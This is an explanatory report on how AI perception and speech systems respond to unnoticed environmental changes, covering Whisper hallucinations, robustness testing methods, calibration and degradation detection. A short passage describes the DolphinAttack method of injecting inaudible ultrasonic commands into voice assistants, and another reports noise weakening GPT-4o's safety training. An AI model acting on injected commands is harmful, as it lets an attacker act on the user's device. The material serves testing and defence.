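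The result doesn't show that noise suppression always harms speech recognition. Chondhekar and colleagues tested only one suppression program, added the noise by computer and used no recordings in which the noise was stronger than the voice. Suppression did help older recognisers trained only on clean speech, and the earlier studies of newer recognisers that Chondhekar and colleagues review had mixed results. Developers can also train suppression and recognition together, so that suppression preserves the information needed for recognition.

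Still, the finding matters because many computers apply noise suppression automatically. A doctor who changes headset or browser may switch it on without knowing. If her notes get worse and she plays back the recording to find out why, it may sound cleaner than before.

To suppress noise, a device with a single microphone has to estimate which part of the sound is the voice. A device with several microphones can also use the direction the sound comes from. *Oído* suggests that when the person speaking is far from the device, using several microphones would help more than switching to a different speech recogniser.

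### Invented text

A speech recogniser can produce text from a recording that contains no speech. Whisper often does this, although the correct transcript is empty. Researchers call such text a hallucination.

The best-known figures on Whisper's hallucinations come from a 2024 study by Koenecke and colleagues, which *How to Reduce Whisper Hallucination* (2026) summarises. They used Whisper to transcribe more than 13,000 clips from AphasiaBank, an archive of recorded speech, mainly from people with aphasia, a language disorder. About 1% of the transcripts contained whole phrases or sentences that nobody had said. Of these invented passages, 38% were harmful, for example because they added violence or falsely suggested that an authority was speaking.

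*Reducing Hallucinated Transcripts in Whisper via Hallucination Space Projection* (2026) notes that Whisper invented text more often in recordings with long pauses or little vocal activity. The error therefore affects some speakers more than others. People with aphasia often pause to find a word, as do many older people and people speaking a second language. Speakers are also unlikely to suspect that a pause caused an error.

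In *Investigation of Whisper ASR Hallucinations Induced by Non-Speech Audio* (2025), Barański, Jasiński and colleagues fed Whisper many kinds of sound without speech. A recent large version produced text for 40.3% of them. Much of this text consisted of a few recurring phrases, including polite acknowledgements and lines typical of video subtitles. Whisper may have learned such lines from web videos whose subtitles continued while nobody was speaking.

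The rate varies greatly with the test sounds. Aparin, Popov and colleagues (2026), in *Whisper Hallucination Detection and Mitigation via Hidden Representation Steering and Sparse AutoEncoders*, measured 86.9% for the same large version on a different collection. In *Whisper-Aware LLM* (2026), four newer recognisers also invented text for 25% to 36% of noise recordings. These figures don't show how often a user at home would see invented text, because many products run the recogniser only after a check detects speech. A faint television or a noisy fan can still pass such a check.

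Barański and colleagues reduced the problem by deleting the recurring phrases from transcripts. This filter takes little computation, but it may also delete a phrase that someone really said. Other methods change the model. *Calm-Whisper* (2025) reduced invented text on non-speech sound by more than 80% without losing accuracy on speech. Aparin and colleagues found that Whisper's internal activity differs measurably when it is about to invent text. They shifted that activity while the model ran, which lowered the rate of invented text from 86.9% to 27.3% but slightly reduced accuracy on real speech.

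Faults in Whisper may spread to other recognisers that developers have trained on its transcripts, though not always in full. One of these, Distil-Whisper, is less prone than Whisper to inventing text in long recordings, according to research cited in *Calm-Whisper*.

### Silence beside a written question

An audio-language model accepts sound and text together and can answer questions about either. *When Silence Matters* (Li, Lin and Lee, 2025) found that a recording of an empty room often changes the model's answer to a typed maths problem, even though it should make no difference.

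They gave six openly available models written questions on arithmetic, science and general knowledge. Each question came alone, with five seconds of silence, with five seconds of faint hiss, or with a real sound such as rain or an animal call. They then counted how often the added sound changed a right answer to a wrong one or the reverse:

$$\text{influence rate} = \frac{n_{\text{right} \to \text{wrong}} + n_{\text{wrong} \to \text{right}}}{N},$$

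where $N$ is the number of questions. This misses changes from one wrong answer to another, so the true share of changed answers is at least as high.

A small model called Qwen2.5-Omni-3B solved 79.15% of the arithmetic problems both without audio and with silent audio. The silence changed the outcome for 10.2% of the problems, but half of these went from wrong to right and half from right to wrong, so a developer who looked only at accuracy would see no effect. Microsoft's Phi-4-multimodal fell from 78.8% to 76.3% on the science questions when given silent audio, and the outcome changed for 15.7% of them.

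Most of the models, including these two, always chose their most likely next word, so random word choice can't explain the changes. But the comparison with no audio input may overstate the room's influence, because merely adding an audio input changes the model's calculation, much as padding changed the predictions of Kasa and colleagues' text models. In a voice assistant, the microphone is usually on already, and only the sound it picks up varies. When Li and colleagues replaced silence with hiss, the outcome changed for 5.7% of Qwen's arithmetic problems, compared with 8.6% when they used real sounds. These figures are closer to the effect a user's surroundings might have, and they are still large for sounds unrelated to the question.

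Longer and louder sounds had more effect, and so did settings that make a model choose its words more randomly. Larger models were affected less, but every model was affected. Telling the models to focus on the useful input gave inconsistent results. Generating eight answers and taking the most common one worked better, though it takes much more computing. With this method, the share of arithmetic problems on which silence affected Qwen fell from 10.2% to 4.3%.

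### What developers disclose about background noise

Developers often publish a system card or model card with a new model to describe its tests and known limits. These cards vary in how they cover background noise, and most cover it briefly.

OpenAI's 2024 system card for GPT-4o, in a passage that ConductAtlas reproduces, reports "anecdotal evidence" that background noise, echo and poor sound quality made the model's safety training less reliable. The company also disclosed that the model sometimes imitated the user's voice in noisy surroundings. OpenAI later added a safeguard against this, according to Windows Central's *OpenAI's GPT-4o model emulates the user's voice in a noisy background*.

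OpenAI's *GPT-Live System Card* (2026) covers the company's newer voice models, which can listen and speak at the same time. It lists "audio-specific perturbations" among the subjects that testers explored, but gives no separate results for them and does not mention background noise. The company's product announcement *Introducing GPT-Live* explains that earlier voice models waited for silence before replying and could mistake a short pause or background noise for the end of the user's turn. A user would have heard this only as an interruption. OpenAI's *Build more natural voice experiences with GPT-Live-1 in the API* (2026) claims that the new model handles noise and silence better. It reports a gain of 30 percentage points over an earlier model on a test of conversational behaviour, which measures skills such as handling pauses and interruptions and doesn't isolate the effect of noise.

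In March, Google DeepMind (2026) referred readers of its card for Gemini 3.1 Flash Live, a model for spoken conversation, to a different model's card for its limitations. Google DeepMind (2026) is more direct in its August card for the Gemini 3.5 audio models, warning that the translation model may not ignore all background sound and that, in one setting, noise may introduce artifacts into the translated speech. Amazon reports that, by its own measurements, its Nova Sonic voice model makes fewer errors than competitors on noisy recordings from distant microphones.

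A buyer could learn from these statements that noise matters. To find out whether a product would work beside an extractor fan, she would need a table like the one for Canary and Parakeet, with error rates at several noise levels and for several kinds of noise.

### Commands that people cannot hear

Ultrasound can affect a microphone even though people can't hear it. In an ideal microphone, the output is proportional to the sound pressure. Real microphones and their amplifiers deviate slightly from this, and a simple description of their output is

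$$y = a\,x + b\,x^2,$$

where $x$ is the incoming sound, $y$ is the electrical signal and $b$ is much smaller than $a$. The squared term creates frequencies that were not in the original sound. If $x$ contains two ultrasonic tones, $y$ also contains a tone at the difference between their frequencies, which can fall within the range of speech. The recogniser then receives an audible-frequency signal from a room that was silent to everyone in it.

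In 2017, researchers at Zhejiang University used this effect in a demonstration they called DolphinAttack. They sent inaudible commands to several commercial voice assistants, which processed them as ordinary speech.

Researchers have since proposed several defences. Manufacturers can design microphones that block more ultrasound before it reaches the parts that distort it. Software can check the signal for traces of distortion that a human voice would not produce. Assistants can also require a familiar voice, an unlocked phone or a confirmation before carrying out a sensitive command. These checks do not depend on detecting ultrasound, so they also limit the damage from commands that the recogniser got wrong.

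Everyday sources of ultrasound, such as some motion sensors and cleaning devices, are very unlikely to produce anything resembling a sentence. At most, they might add a little noise to a recording made nearby.

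## Testing for reactions to unnoticed changes

An AI system's behaviour can vary from run to run even when nothing in the room changes. To separate this variation from reactions to changes that users don't notice, a test has to measure how often the behaviour changes when the room changes and how often it changes when the room stays the same.

### Setting up a paired test

The tester first chooses one environmental variable and two values for it. In a kitchen, the variable might be the noise of an extractor fan, and the two values its usual level and 2 decibels louder.

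The next step is to establish that people don't notice the change. Published thresholds are a starting point, and 2 decibels is less than the 3 that listeners needed in McShefferty and colleagues' experiment. Checking with people like the product's users is safer. They hear two stretches of fan noise, which have the same level half of the time, and say whether the levels differ. If at least 59 of 100 answers are correct, guessing is an unlikely explanation, and the change is too noticeable for the test. In *Assessing Visually-Continuous Corruption Robustness of Neural Networks Relative to Human Performance*, Shen, Hu and colleagues (2024) used a similar check, which took about five minutes, to find alterations to pictures that people could not tell apart.

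A score near 50% from a few listeners doesn't prove that nobody notices the change. For conditions that people notice but disregard, such as an obvious echo, the tester should instead ask people whether they would expect the assistant to behave differently.

The tester then records paired trials. A loudspeaker plays the same recorded command at both fan levels, so that only the noise differs. Fifty commands in twenty voices give 1,000 changed pairs. The tester also records 1,000 repeat pairs, in which the fan level stays the same. Half of these are at the usual level and half at the louder one. The recordings are made in random order so that other changes during the day don't affect one fan level more than the other.

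Finally, the tester counts the pairs in which the assistant acted differently. For a timer or a light switch, it is obvious what counts as different. For a robot's movements, the tester has to set a tolerance before seeing the results.

### The excess flip rate

The flip rate is the share of pairs in which the output differs. Subtracting the flip rate of the repeats from that of the changed pairs gives the excess flip rate:

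$$E = \frac{f_{\text{changed}}}{n_{\text{changed}}} - \frac{f_{\text{repeat}}}{n_{\text{repeat}}},$$

where $f$ counts flips and $n$ counts pairs. With 80 flips in 1,000 changed pairs and 30 in 1,000 repeats, the excess is 8% minus 3%, or 5 percentage points. Its 95% interval is approximately

$$0.05 \pm 1.96\sqrt{\frac{0.08 \times 0.92}{1000} + \frac{0.03 \times 0.97}{1000}} \approx 0.05 \pm 0.02,$$

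or 3 to 7 points. If the tester had recorded only 100 pairs of each kind and found the same rates, the interval would run from −1 to 11 points and could not rule out that the fan had no effect. The formula also assumes that the pairs are independent. Pairs that share a voice or a command are not, so the real interval is probably somewhat wider.

Without the repeats, the tester would report 8% and blame the fan for flips that would have happened anyway. The error can be much larger in systems that vary a lot from run to run. When Cowling dimmed the room around a robot arm, outcomes at the same ball position differed in 11 of 40 pairs, or 27.5%. But an accidental repeat in similar light differed from the earlier run at 4 of 10 positions, or 40%, so run-to-run variation alone could account for the differences seen when the room was dimmed.

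Language models also often fail a consistency check in one run and pass it in another. In *Metamorphic Testing of Large Language Models for Natural Language Processing* (2025), researchers took 99,099 sets of related inputs on which a model had failed such a check and ran each set nine more times. Only 28% failed in all ten runs, and 38% failed in five or fewer.

A little algebra shows what the excess flip rate measures. Suppose the assistant obeys a certain command with probability $p$ at the usual fan level and $q$ at the louder one. The outcomes of a changed pair differ with probability $p(1-q) + q(1-p)$. Those of a repeat differ with probability $2p(1-p)$ at the usual level and $2q(1-q)$ at the louder one. Subtracting the average of the two repeat rates leaves

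$$E = (p - q)^2.$$

If the command's success rate falls from 95% to 30%, the excess is 42 points. If it falls from 95% to 90%, the excess is only a quarter of a point, which is too small for a test of this size to detect. Testers should therefore report the success rates as well. They still need the flip rate for cases where gains and losses cancel out, as they did when Li and colleagues added silence to arithmetic problems.

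It also follows from the algebra that the tester needs repeats at both levels. If success falls from 95% at the usual level to 50% at the changed level, changed pairs flip half the time. Repeats at the usual level flip in 9.5% of cases, so using only those would give an excess of about 40 points, instead of about 20 with repeats at both levels.

### Metamorphic testing

Testers often don't know the correct output for an input, but they know how two outputs should be related. For example, someone who doesn't know the sine of 1.3 can still check that a program's answer for −1.3 is the negative of its answer for 1.3. *DeepRoad* (2018) uses the sine function to explain such rules, known as metamorphic relations, and applies them to self-driving software. When a change in light should not matter, the relation is that the output stays the same.

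*DeepXplore* (Pei, Cao and colleagues, 2017) gave an early demonstration of the problem. A steering model built to Nvidia's design correctly turned left in one picture of a road, but turned right, into the guardrail, in a slightly darker version. DeepXplore found such errors by running several models on the same picture and altering it until they disagreed, rather than by using metamorphic relations. Finding a disagreement took about a second on average. The method misses any mistake that all the models share. It also searches for failures, so the number it finds doesn't show how often they would occur on a road.

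In the same year, Tian, Jana and colleagues (2017), in *DeepTest*, applied a metamorphic relation to one steering model at a time. They changed the brightness and contrast of road pictures, blurred them or added artificial rain and fog, and expected the steering angle to stay about the same. A car can safely steer at slightly different angles, so they allowed some error:

$$(\hat{\theta} - \theta_t)^2 \leq \lambda \, \text{MSE},$$

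where $\hat{\theta}$ is the human driver's angle, $\theta_t$ is the model's angle on the altered picture, MSE is the model's average squared error on the original pictures and $\lambda$ sets the tolerance. The number of reported failures depended heavily on $\lambda$. With other settings unchanged, simple alterations such as brightness and blur produced 23,391 failures when $\lambda$ was 1, 330 when it was 5 and 3 when it was 10. At the middle setting, with rain, fog and combined alterations included, the total was 6,339. Tian and colleagues checked these by eye and judged that the steering was safe in 130 of them.

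In recent work, the failure rate still depends on the tolerance chosen. Valle, Segura and colleagues (2026), in *Metamorphic Testing of Vision-Language Action-Enabled Robots*, ran five vision-language-action models on simulated robot arms. They began with 1,864 successful runs and repeated each with five alterations, including a small change in brightness, a synonym in the instruction and an irrelevant object on the table. They then measured the distance between the arm's original and altered paths. With a tolerance of 10 centimetres, 77% of the 9,320 altered runs broke the relation expected between the two paths. The share fell to 48% at 20 centimetres and 25% at 30.

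We can learn little about the robots from these percentages, because Valle and colleagues chose the tolerances from preliminary results, near the 20th, 50th and 80th percentiles of the distances. That choice largely determined the violation rates of roughly 80%, 50% and 20%. The experiment also didn't repeat any runs unchanged, and it started only from successful runs. A model with a 60% chance of success on each attempt would fail about 40% of those tasks the second time, even if nothing had changed. The method did reveal collisions and unsteady movements in runs that still completed the task, which a check of only the final result would have missed.

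Testers can make the tolerance less arbitrary by tying it to the consequences. *Search-based Robustness Testing of Laptop Refurbishing Robotic Software* (2026) sorts deviations into minor, small, moderate and large, and counts only the last two as violations. Experts who know how much variation the task allows set the limits.

A system would pass every test of this kind if it always gave the same answer, or if it made the same mistake before and after the change. Testers therefore also need changes that should alter the output. *TigAug* (2025), a method for testing traffic-light detectors, adds weather and camera effects to road pictures, which should leave the detections the same. It also changes the state of the traffic light, which should change the detection to match. Testers have to find out separately which changes people notice, because metamorphic testing doesn't establish that.

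### Requirements based on human performance

Hu, Salay and colleagues (2022), in *If a Human Can See It, So Should Your System*, used people to decide how much change a vision model should tolerate. Their rule is that a change in a picture should not affect the model's decision if it doesn't affect a person's.

About 2,000 participants saw pictures for a fifth of a second each and said whether each one showed a car. Some pictures were unaltered, and the rest had one of eight alterations, such as frost, blur or a change in brightness. The researchers scored each alteration from 0 (no visible loss of quality) to 1 (nothing recognisable left), using a formula that estimates how much visual information remains. They looked for the score at which people's answers became significantly worse. For frost, people's accuracy did not drop significantly until the score passed 0.84, so a model's accuracy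 should not drop before that point either.

A second requirement is that the model's answers stay consistent before and after the alteration, which can be checked without correct labels. Hu and colleagues used the model's consistency on the 5% of pictures that had changed least as their baseline, rather than perfect agreement. This baseline serves much the same purpose as the repeats in a paired test.

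None of 13 models met the requirements with 95% confidence. Even a model that was exactly as accurate on altered pictures as on originals would pass only about one time in 20, because passing required strong evidence that it lost nothing. ResNet-50, for example, was right on 99.5% of original pictures and 99.1% of noisy ones, a difference smaller than its standard error. Some other shortfalls were substantial, such as one model's consistency on small, low-resolution pictures with altered contrast, which was 10 points below its baseline.

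This method includes changes that people notice, such as heavy frost through which they can still recognise a car. It therefore suits conditions that people see but discount, while a test for unnoticed changes would use a much smaller range. The thresholds apply only to one task and one kind of picture, and Hu and colleagues found different ones for the low-resolution set.

### Comparing people and models over the whole range

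Most tests of altered pictures apply each alteration at a few fixed strengths. ImageNet-C, a widely used benchmark, uses five. Shen and colleagues found that these five covered only 33% to 59% of the range from no visible change to complete loss, depending on the alteration. For one common type of noise, ImageNet-C contained almost no pictures from the milder half of the range, where people are least likely to notice a change.

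Shen and colleagues instead drew the strengths at random from the full range. They tested 14 alterations on a range of models and 7,718 people, who sorted pictures into 16 categories after seeing them for a fifth of a second. The results form one curve for accuracy and another for consistency. Each curve's average is the area under it, which for consistency is

$$R_p = \int_0^1 p(v)\,dv,$$

where $p(v)$ is the share of answers that stay the same when the visible change is $v$.

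Two models had nearly the same accuracy on ImageNet-C's noisy pictures, but one was more accurate than the other once the test included mild noise. No model matched people's accuracy over the whole range of changes, and the gap was largest for blur. But the three best models were more consistent than people at every level of one type of noise, and all the models were more consistent than people when that noise was mild.

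That last result may make the models look better than they are. No participant saw the same picture twice, so the human figure compares answers from different people, who would sometimes disagree even about an unchanged picture. The average $R_p$ also gives as much weight to ruined pictures as to slightly altered ones. A model could therefore have a good average and still be unreliable when the change is small, so a tester interested in hidden sensitivity should look at that part of the curve.

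People performed about equally well with four types of noise, but when the noise was strong, most models performed better with one type than with another. A model that passes a test with one type of noise may therefore fail with another that looks the same to its user.

### Triggering conditions in ISO 21448

A car whose sensors and software work as designed can still cause an accident in a situation its designers did not foresee. ISO 21448, an international standard for road vehicles, covers such hazards under the name "safety of the intended functionality". A triggering condition is a circumstance, such as glare or an unusual reflection, that exposes a weakness in the design and can lead to dangerous behaviour. The flashing lights that disrupted car detection in Feldman and colleagues' recordings are a likely example.

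*A Systematic Literature Review on Safety of the Intended Functionality* (2025) describes how, under the standard, engineers define where and when the system is supposed to operate, identify conditions there that could impair it, and turn these into test scenarios. *Safety of the Intended Functionality Concept Integration into a Validation Tool Suite* (2023) compares the system's performance with and without each suspected condition. A difference confirms the suspicion, and further tests find the level at which the condition starts to matter. This comparison is close to a paired test, and unchanged repeats would strengthen it in the same way.

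The standard is less specific about how to find conditions that nobody has thought of. According to *A Review of Testing Object-Based Environment Perception for Safe Automated Driving* (2021), an earlier version required manufacturers to identify such conditions but left the design of the tests open. In *Discovery of Perception Performance Limiting Triggering Conditions in Automated Driving* (2023), Adee and Glaeser of the car supplier Bosch also found no concrete method in the standard for discovering new conditions. They propose using statistical tests to pick out relevant scenes from recorded drives. Experts study those scenes for possible causes and add the causes to a probability model, which the researchers test again.

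Some triggering conditions, such as fog, are visible to every driver. A manufacturer that followed the standard could therefore list many conditions without knowing which ones its customers would fail to notice.

### Choosing among combinations

Conditions also occur together, and testers cannot try every combination. Ten conditions with five levels each give almost ten million combinations. More test driving does not reliably solve this, because a rare combination may never come up.

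Combinatorial testing reduces the number of tests by covering every pair of levels instead of every complete combination. Brightness, colour, direction of light and background noise, with three levels each, give 81 combinations, but nine well-chosen tests can cover every pair of levels from different conditions. *On Testing Machine Learning Programs* (2018) describes an adaptation of this idea to deep learning. Testing pairs can miss failures that need three conditions at once, but starting with pairs is sensible because Fei and colleagues' robot model did worse under two changes together than the effect of each alone suggested.

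Tian and colleagues' program combined alterations at random and favoured combinations that activated neurons, the model's individual computing units, that had not been activated before. In one steering model, the share of neurons activated at least once rose from 46% with the original pictures to 88%. But activating more neurons does not necessarily reveal more dangerous situations. The correlation between this share and the steering angle was 0.78 in one model and only about −0.1 in the other two.

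Other testers search directly for the worst result, as Watanabe and colleagues did when they looked for the most damaging spotlight. To estimate how often users will meet a problem, testers instead have to sample conditions in proportion to how often they occur in homes or on roads.

### Simulated changes and real ones

A computer can darken a thousand pictures in seconds, producing pairs that differ only in brightness. It can also produce many levels of brightness. *ChunkVLA-AM* (2026), a study of a robot arm for 3D printing workshops, evaluated ten recorded movements at 181 levels. Extreme overexposure raised the average sideways error to 2.3 millimetres. Repeating all ten movements at each level on the physical arm would have taken 1,810 runs. However, the results show only errors in the predicted movements, not whether the robot would have failed at its task.

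Edited pictures also leave out the adjustments a camera makes, so they can make a model look more sensitive to a dim room than it is. Cowling suggests this may partly explain why lighting was among the most damaging changes for robots in one simulated benchmark but among the easier ones to handle in a study with a real robot.

Tests on edited pictures can also miss reactions that a real change in light would cause. A darkened picture lacks the extra blur from a longer exposure, and it doesn't show what happens when a camera switches to infrared. Even the darkening may be unrealistic. DeepXplore simulated lighting by adding or subtracting the same amount from every pixel, but halving the light in a room darkens bright surfaces by a larger amount than dark ones. Tian and colleagues acknowledge that their artificial rain and fog might not match any real weather.

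Sound tests have similar problems. A tester who adds fan noise to a finished recording bypasses the device's automatic gain and noise suppression. People also tend to raise their voices in a noisy room, but a recorded voice stays the same.

Tests in real rooms include all of this, but they are slow, and other things change along with the light. They also measure the whole device, so a good result may be due to the camera instead of the model. To test the model alone, Cowling advises locking the exposure at the setting used in training and saying so in the results. Testing with automatic exposure on is more informative for users, because that is how the device will run at home.

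A sensible compromise is to use simulation to find the levels at which the output starts to change, then test the most important pairs again in a real room, including repeat captures with nothing changed. These repeats matter even for a model that always gives the same output for the same file. Such a model has a flip rate of zero when run twice on a stored picture, but a camera never takes exactly the same picture twice, so a fair baseline needs a second photograph of the unchanged room.

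## How a system can detect that its own input has worsened

A tester can record the same command at two levels of fan noise and compare the results, but an assistant in someone's kitchen has only the noisy recording. Any warning therefore has to come from degradation detection, a system's own check on whether its sensor input is still good enough to rely on. If the input fails this check, the system can warn its user, switch to another sensor or abstain, which means declining to answer or act.

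### Measuring the picture or the sound

The simplest checks measure the input directly. A program can calculate a picture's average brightness and count the pixels that are at maximum brightness and so hold no detail. Blur spreads each edge over several pixels, so the program can estimate blur from how sharply brightness changes between neighbouring pixels. Noise appears as variation within a patch that should be uniform, such as a painted wall. For speech, the program can measure background noise during the pauses between words. If the sound has 1 unit of power in the pauses and 11 while someone talks, the voice contributes about 10 and the signal-to-noise ratio is about 10 decibels.

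These measures need little computation, and a user can understand a message based on them, such as "too dark". But they can cause false alarms in ordinary scenes, because a blank wall has as few sharp edges as a blurred bookcase. Averages also hide local problems. In the backlit hallway, the bright window and the resident's dark face may average out to half the maximum brightness, which is the level a simple automatic exposure is designed to reach. Measuring only the face would work better, but the camera has to find the face first, and the darkness makes that harder.

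Automatic adjustments can also hide a change from the check. In Cowling's dimmed room, the front camera's images stayed almost as bright as before, so a check on image brightness would have detected almost no change. The camera's exposure time and gain would probably have revealed the drop in light, but an alert would have done little good, because the robot arm succeeded about as often in the dim room. Noise suppression lowers the measured noise, but it raised the speech recognisers' error rates in every condition that Chondhekar and colleagues tested. A check placed after noise suppression could therefore report an improvement while the transcripts got worse.

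A quality measure is useful only if tests have linked its values to the errors of the model that receives the input. For example, a developer who accepts one wrong word in twenty from the speech recogniser Canary would set the limit near 0 decibels, below which Canary's errors rise steeply. Another recogniser or kind of noise would need a different limit.

### Comparing the input with the training data

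A system can also check whether its input looks unlike the data its model learned from, without knowing what is wrong with it. The developer describes each training picture by a list of measurements, often taken from the activity inside the model, and records their averages and how they vary together. A common measure of how far a new picture lies from the training data is the Mahalanobis distance:

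$$d = \sqrt{(x - \mu)^{T}\, \Sigma^{-1} (x - \mu)},$$

where $x$ is the list of measurements for the new picture, $\mu$ is the list of averages and $\Sigma$ is a table of how the measurements vary together. With a single measurement, this is just the number of standard deviations from the average. If the training pictures have an average brightness of 120 and a standard deviation of 20, a picture with a brightness of 180 has a distance of 3. With several measurements, the formula also picks up odd combinations. If bright training pictures were nearly always colourful, a bright but pale picture is unusual even when its brightness and its colour are each quite normal.

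The developer then picks a cutoff, for example one that 99% of ordinary pictures kept out of training fall below. This sets the false alarm rate at about 1% in ordinary conditions but doesn't determine how many bad pictures the check will catch.

A check that compares new images with the training images can flag images that the system handles well. In Cowling's experiment, the front camera's images from the dim room resembled the training images more closely than those from the bright room did. Such a check might have flagged the bright room and passed the dim one, although the robot did about equally well in both. The check can also pass a bad image, because a picture of the hallway can resemble the training pictures overall while the face, which covers a small part of it, is too dark to recognise.

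The comparison seems better suited to choosing between pictures than to judging a single one. It helped Im and colleagues pick the best of many photographs of one scene, which is an easier task because only the camera settings varied.

### Why confidence is not enough

Most models already produce a confidence score, so the cheapest check is to act only when the score is high. This works if the scores are *calibrated*, meaning that predictions with a score of 0.9 are right 90% of the time, and so on for every other score:

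$$P(\text{correct} \mid \text{score} = c) = c.$$

A developer can test whether a system's confidence scores match its accuracy only where the right answers are known, and the result holds only for conditions like those in the test. Suppose that in good light, a door camera is right in 90 of 100 cases when it gives a score of 0.9. At dusk, it may be right in only 65 of 100 cases with the same score. Someone who sees only the score cannot tell that accuracy has dropped, and the camera cannot check its answers because it has no record of who was really at the door.

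Ovadia, Fertig and colleagues (2019), in *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?*, tested models on pictures altered more and more strongly, for example with noise and blur. As the alterations grew, the models' accuracy fell and so did their calibration, meaning how well their confidence matched their accuracy. Good calibration on ordinary pictures did not reliably predict good calibration on altered ones. One popular remedy, which rescales a model's scores to match its results on ordinary pictures, fell behind other methods as the alterations grew. Ensembles, which average the predictions of several separately trained models, generally performed best, though their calibration also declined.

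In *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2021), Minderer, Djolonga and colleagues found that recent image classifiers were among the best calibrated and that their calibration declined less when the data changed. Choosing photographs by confidence, as Lens does, raises accuracy, so confidence carries information about image quality. But the method still fails when a model is confident in a wrong answer.

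A confidence score measures how well one known answer fits compared with the others, not whether the input is good enough to support any of them. If stronger contrast doubles every feature that a simple model measures in a picture, the sum $z$ behind its score might rise from 2 to 4 and the score from 0.88 to 0.98. The model looks much more certain, although the picture contains no new evidence about who or what is in it.

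Programs that search a picture for objects have another weakness, because they report scores only for what they find. When emergency lights disrupt a detector, as in Feldman and colleagues' recordings, its confidence in a car can fall far below the threshold for reporting it. The rest of the system then receives no report of the car, rather than a low score it could act on. A sudden disappearance is a more useful warning sign, since a car that filled the lane a tenth of a second ago can't have left it.

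### Disagreement between sensors

A second sensor can reveal a failure that the first gives no sign of if it works on a different principle. Radar sends out radio waves, lidar sends out laser pulses, and both measure the reflections, so they depend much less on surrounding light than a camera does. If the radar detects something 40 metres ahead and the camera software reports an empty road, at least one of them is wrong, and the car can slow down before it is clear which.

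Carmakers differ on whether this is worth the extra hardware. According to Yeniçağ's *Elon Musk'tan otonom sürüş itirafı*, a Turkish news report from October 2026, Waymo's self-driving cars carry 13 cameras, four lidars and six radars, while Tesla relies on cameras alone. In the same report, Tesla's chief executive, Elon Musk, names dark, low-contrast animals on grey asphalt as a major difficulty in driving at night.

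A second sensor helps less if it tends to fail at the same time as the first. Suppose a camera misses 1% of obstacles and a lidar misses 2%. If the misses are independent, both sensors miss the same obstacle in 0.02% of cases, or one in 5,000. But dense fog impairs both. If a tenth of the lidar's misses coincide with the camera's, the shared misses rise to 0.2%, ten times as many. Two similar cameras facing the same low sun may both fail to show a pedestrian, and the system will then detect no disagreement between them.

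A second sensor also adds its own false alarms. Radar reflects strongly off metal, so a harmless overhead sign can look like an obstacle. Household devices often have only one camera and perhaps a few microphones close together. Comparing the microphones can show that dust has blocked one, but it may not reveal noise from the extractor fan, because all of them pick it up. Without a second kind of sensor, a device can still compare its current input with its input from a minute ago, or compare the answers of several models (an ensemble).

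### How many alerts are true

Even a good detector can produce mostly false alerts if poor input is rare. Suppose that a device checks its input once a second and that the input is degraded 1% of the time. The detector catches 90% of the degraded seconds and raises a false alarm in 2% of the others. Of 10,000 seconds, 100 are degraded, and the detector catches 90 of them. It also raises 198 false alarms in the remaining 9,900. The share of alerts that are true is

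$$\frac{0.01 \times 0.90}{0.01 \times 0.90 + 0.99 \times 0.02} = \frac{90}{288} \approx 31\%.$$

Catching every degraded second would raise the share of alerts that are true only to about 34%, because the false alarms would remain. Halving the false alarm rate would raise it to 48%. On a coast where fog degrades the input 10% of the time, 83% of the same detector's alerts would be true. An owner there and an owner in a dry inland town could therefore reasonably disagree about whether the product's warnings are any good.

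The easiest way to reduce false alarms is to require stronger evidence before alerting, but the detector then misses more degraded seconds. With a stricter threshold, it might raise false alarms in only 0.2% of good seconds. Three in four alerts would then be correct, but the detector would miss 40 of the 100 degraded seconds instead of 10.

Another way to reduce false alarms is to wait until several checks in a row fail. If the detector needs three failures a second apart, its alert comes two seconds after the first failure, and a car travelling at 108 kilometres an hour covers 60 metres in that time. Waiting also removes only some false alarms, because whatever misled the detector, such as a wet road shining in the sun, often lasts for many seconds.

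The right balance depends on the cost of each mistake. If $p$ is the probability that the input is degraded, an alert is worthwhile when

$$p > \frac{C_{\text{false}}}{C_{\text{false}} + C_{\text{miss}}},$$

where $C_{\text{false}}$ is the cost of a false alarm and $C_{\text{miss}}$ is the cost of a missed warning. If a missed warning is 99 times as costly, the system should alert at any probability above 1%. For a car, then, a detector whose alerts are mostly false may be a sensible design.

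This rule assumes that a false alarm always does the same amount of harm, but people who have checked the road many times and found nothing wrong may stop checking. Mozannar's MIT lecture slides, *Human-AI interaction* (2022), summarise research on a comparable problem, medication warnings in electronic patient records. Clinicians overrode about half of the warnings in one study and 90% in others. Only about half of the overrides in the first study were appropriate. Mozannar gives alert fatigue as a possible cause.

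### Refused photographs in Thai clinics

A system that abstains avoids some wrong answers, but someone has to deal with the cases it declined. Both effects appeared with a Google system that grades photographs of the retina for diabetic retinopathy, an eye disease caused by diabetes that can lead to blindness. In *A Human-Centered Evaluation of a Deep Learning System Deployed in Clinics*, Beede, Baylor and colleagues (2020) observed and interviewed nurses at eleven clinics across Thailand. According to Google's *Healthcare AI systems that put people at the center*, the fieldwork took place in the provinces of Pathum Thani and Chiang Mai.

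*Deep learning versus human graders for classifying diabetic retinopathy severity* (2019) compared the system with human graders on 25,326 images from Thailand's national screening programme. All of these images were gradable, so this earlier laboratory study could not show how often the system would refuse a photograph. According to Mozannar's summary of the fieldwork, the system refused about 20% of the images that nurses took in the clinics. The causes included imperfect lighting, old cameras and too little time to align patients with the camera, in clinics that saw about 200 patients a day.

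A room that looks well lit to the people in it can produce a worse photograph than a dim one. The camera photographs the retina through the pupil, which narrows in bright light. Less of the camera's light then reaches the retina and returns, so the photograph comes out darker. Mozannar doesn't separate the refusals due to lighting from those due to the other causes.

The share of patients with a refused image may have been higher than the share of images refused. If each patient has one photograph of each eye, and each photograph has an independent 20% chance of refusal, then 36% of patients have at least one refused image. But a patient who has small pupils or moves their head is likely to have trouble with both eyes, so the true figure would be between 20% and 36%.

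Patients whose images the system rejected had to travel to see an ophthalmologist. Previously, they would only have waited for someone to read the photograph, so the new system made screening harder for them. Nurses also found the rejections frustrating. One said, "Some images are blurry, and I can still read it, but the system can't."

The system may have been right to refuse the images the nurse complained about, even if they looked usable to her, because Baek, Park and colleagues found photographs that people could read easily and a model could not. Whether the limit was too strict depends on how often the software would have misjudged the refused images, which researchers can find out by having specialists grade those images too. A patient wrongly told she has no disease could lose her sight, which is a good reason for a strict limit. An unnecessary trip does far less harm, but refusing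 a fifth of the images could mean many trips, and some patients may never make the journey.

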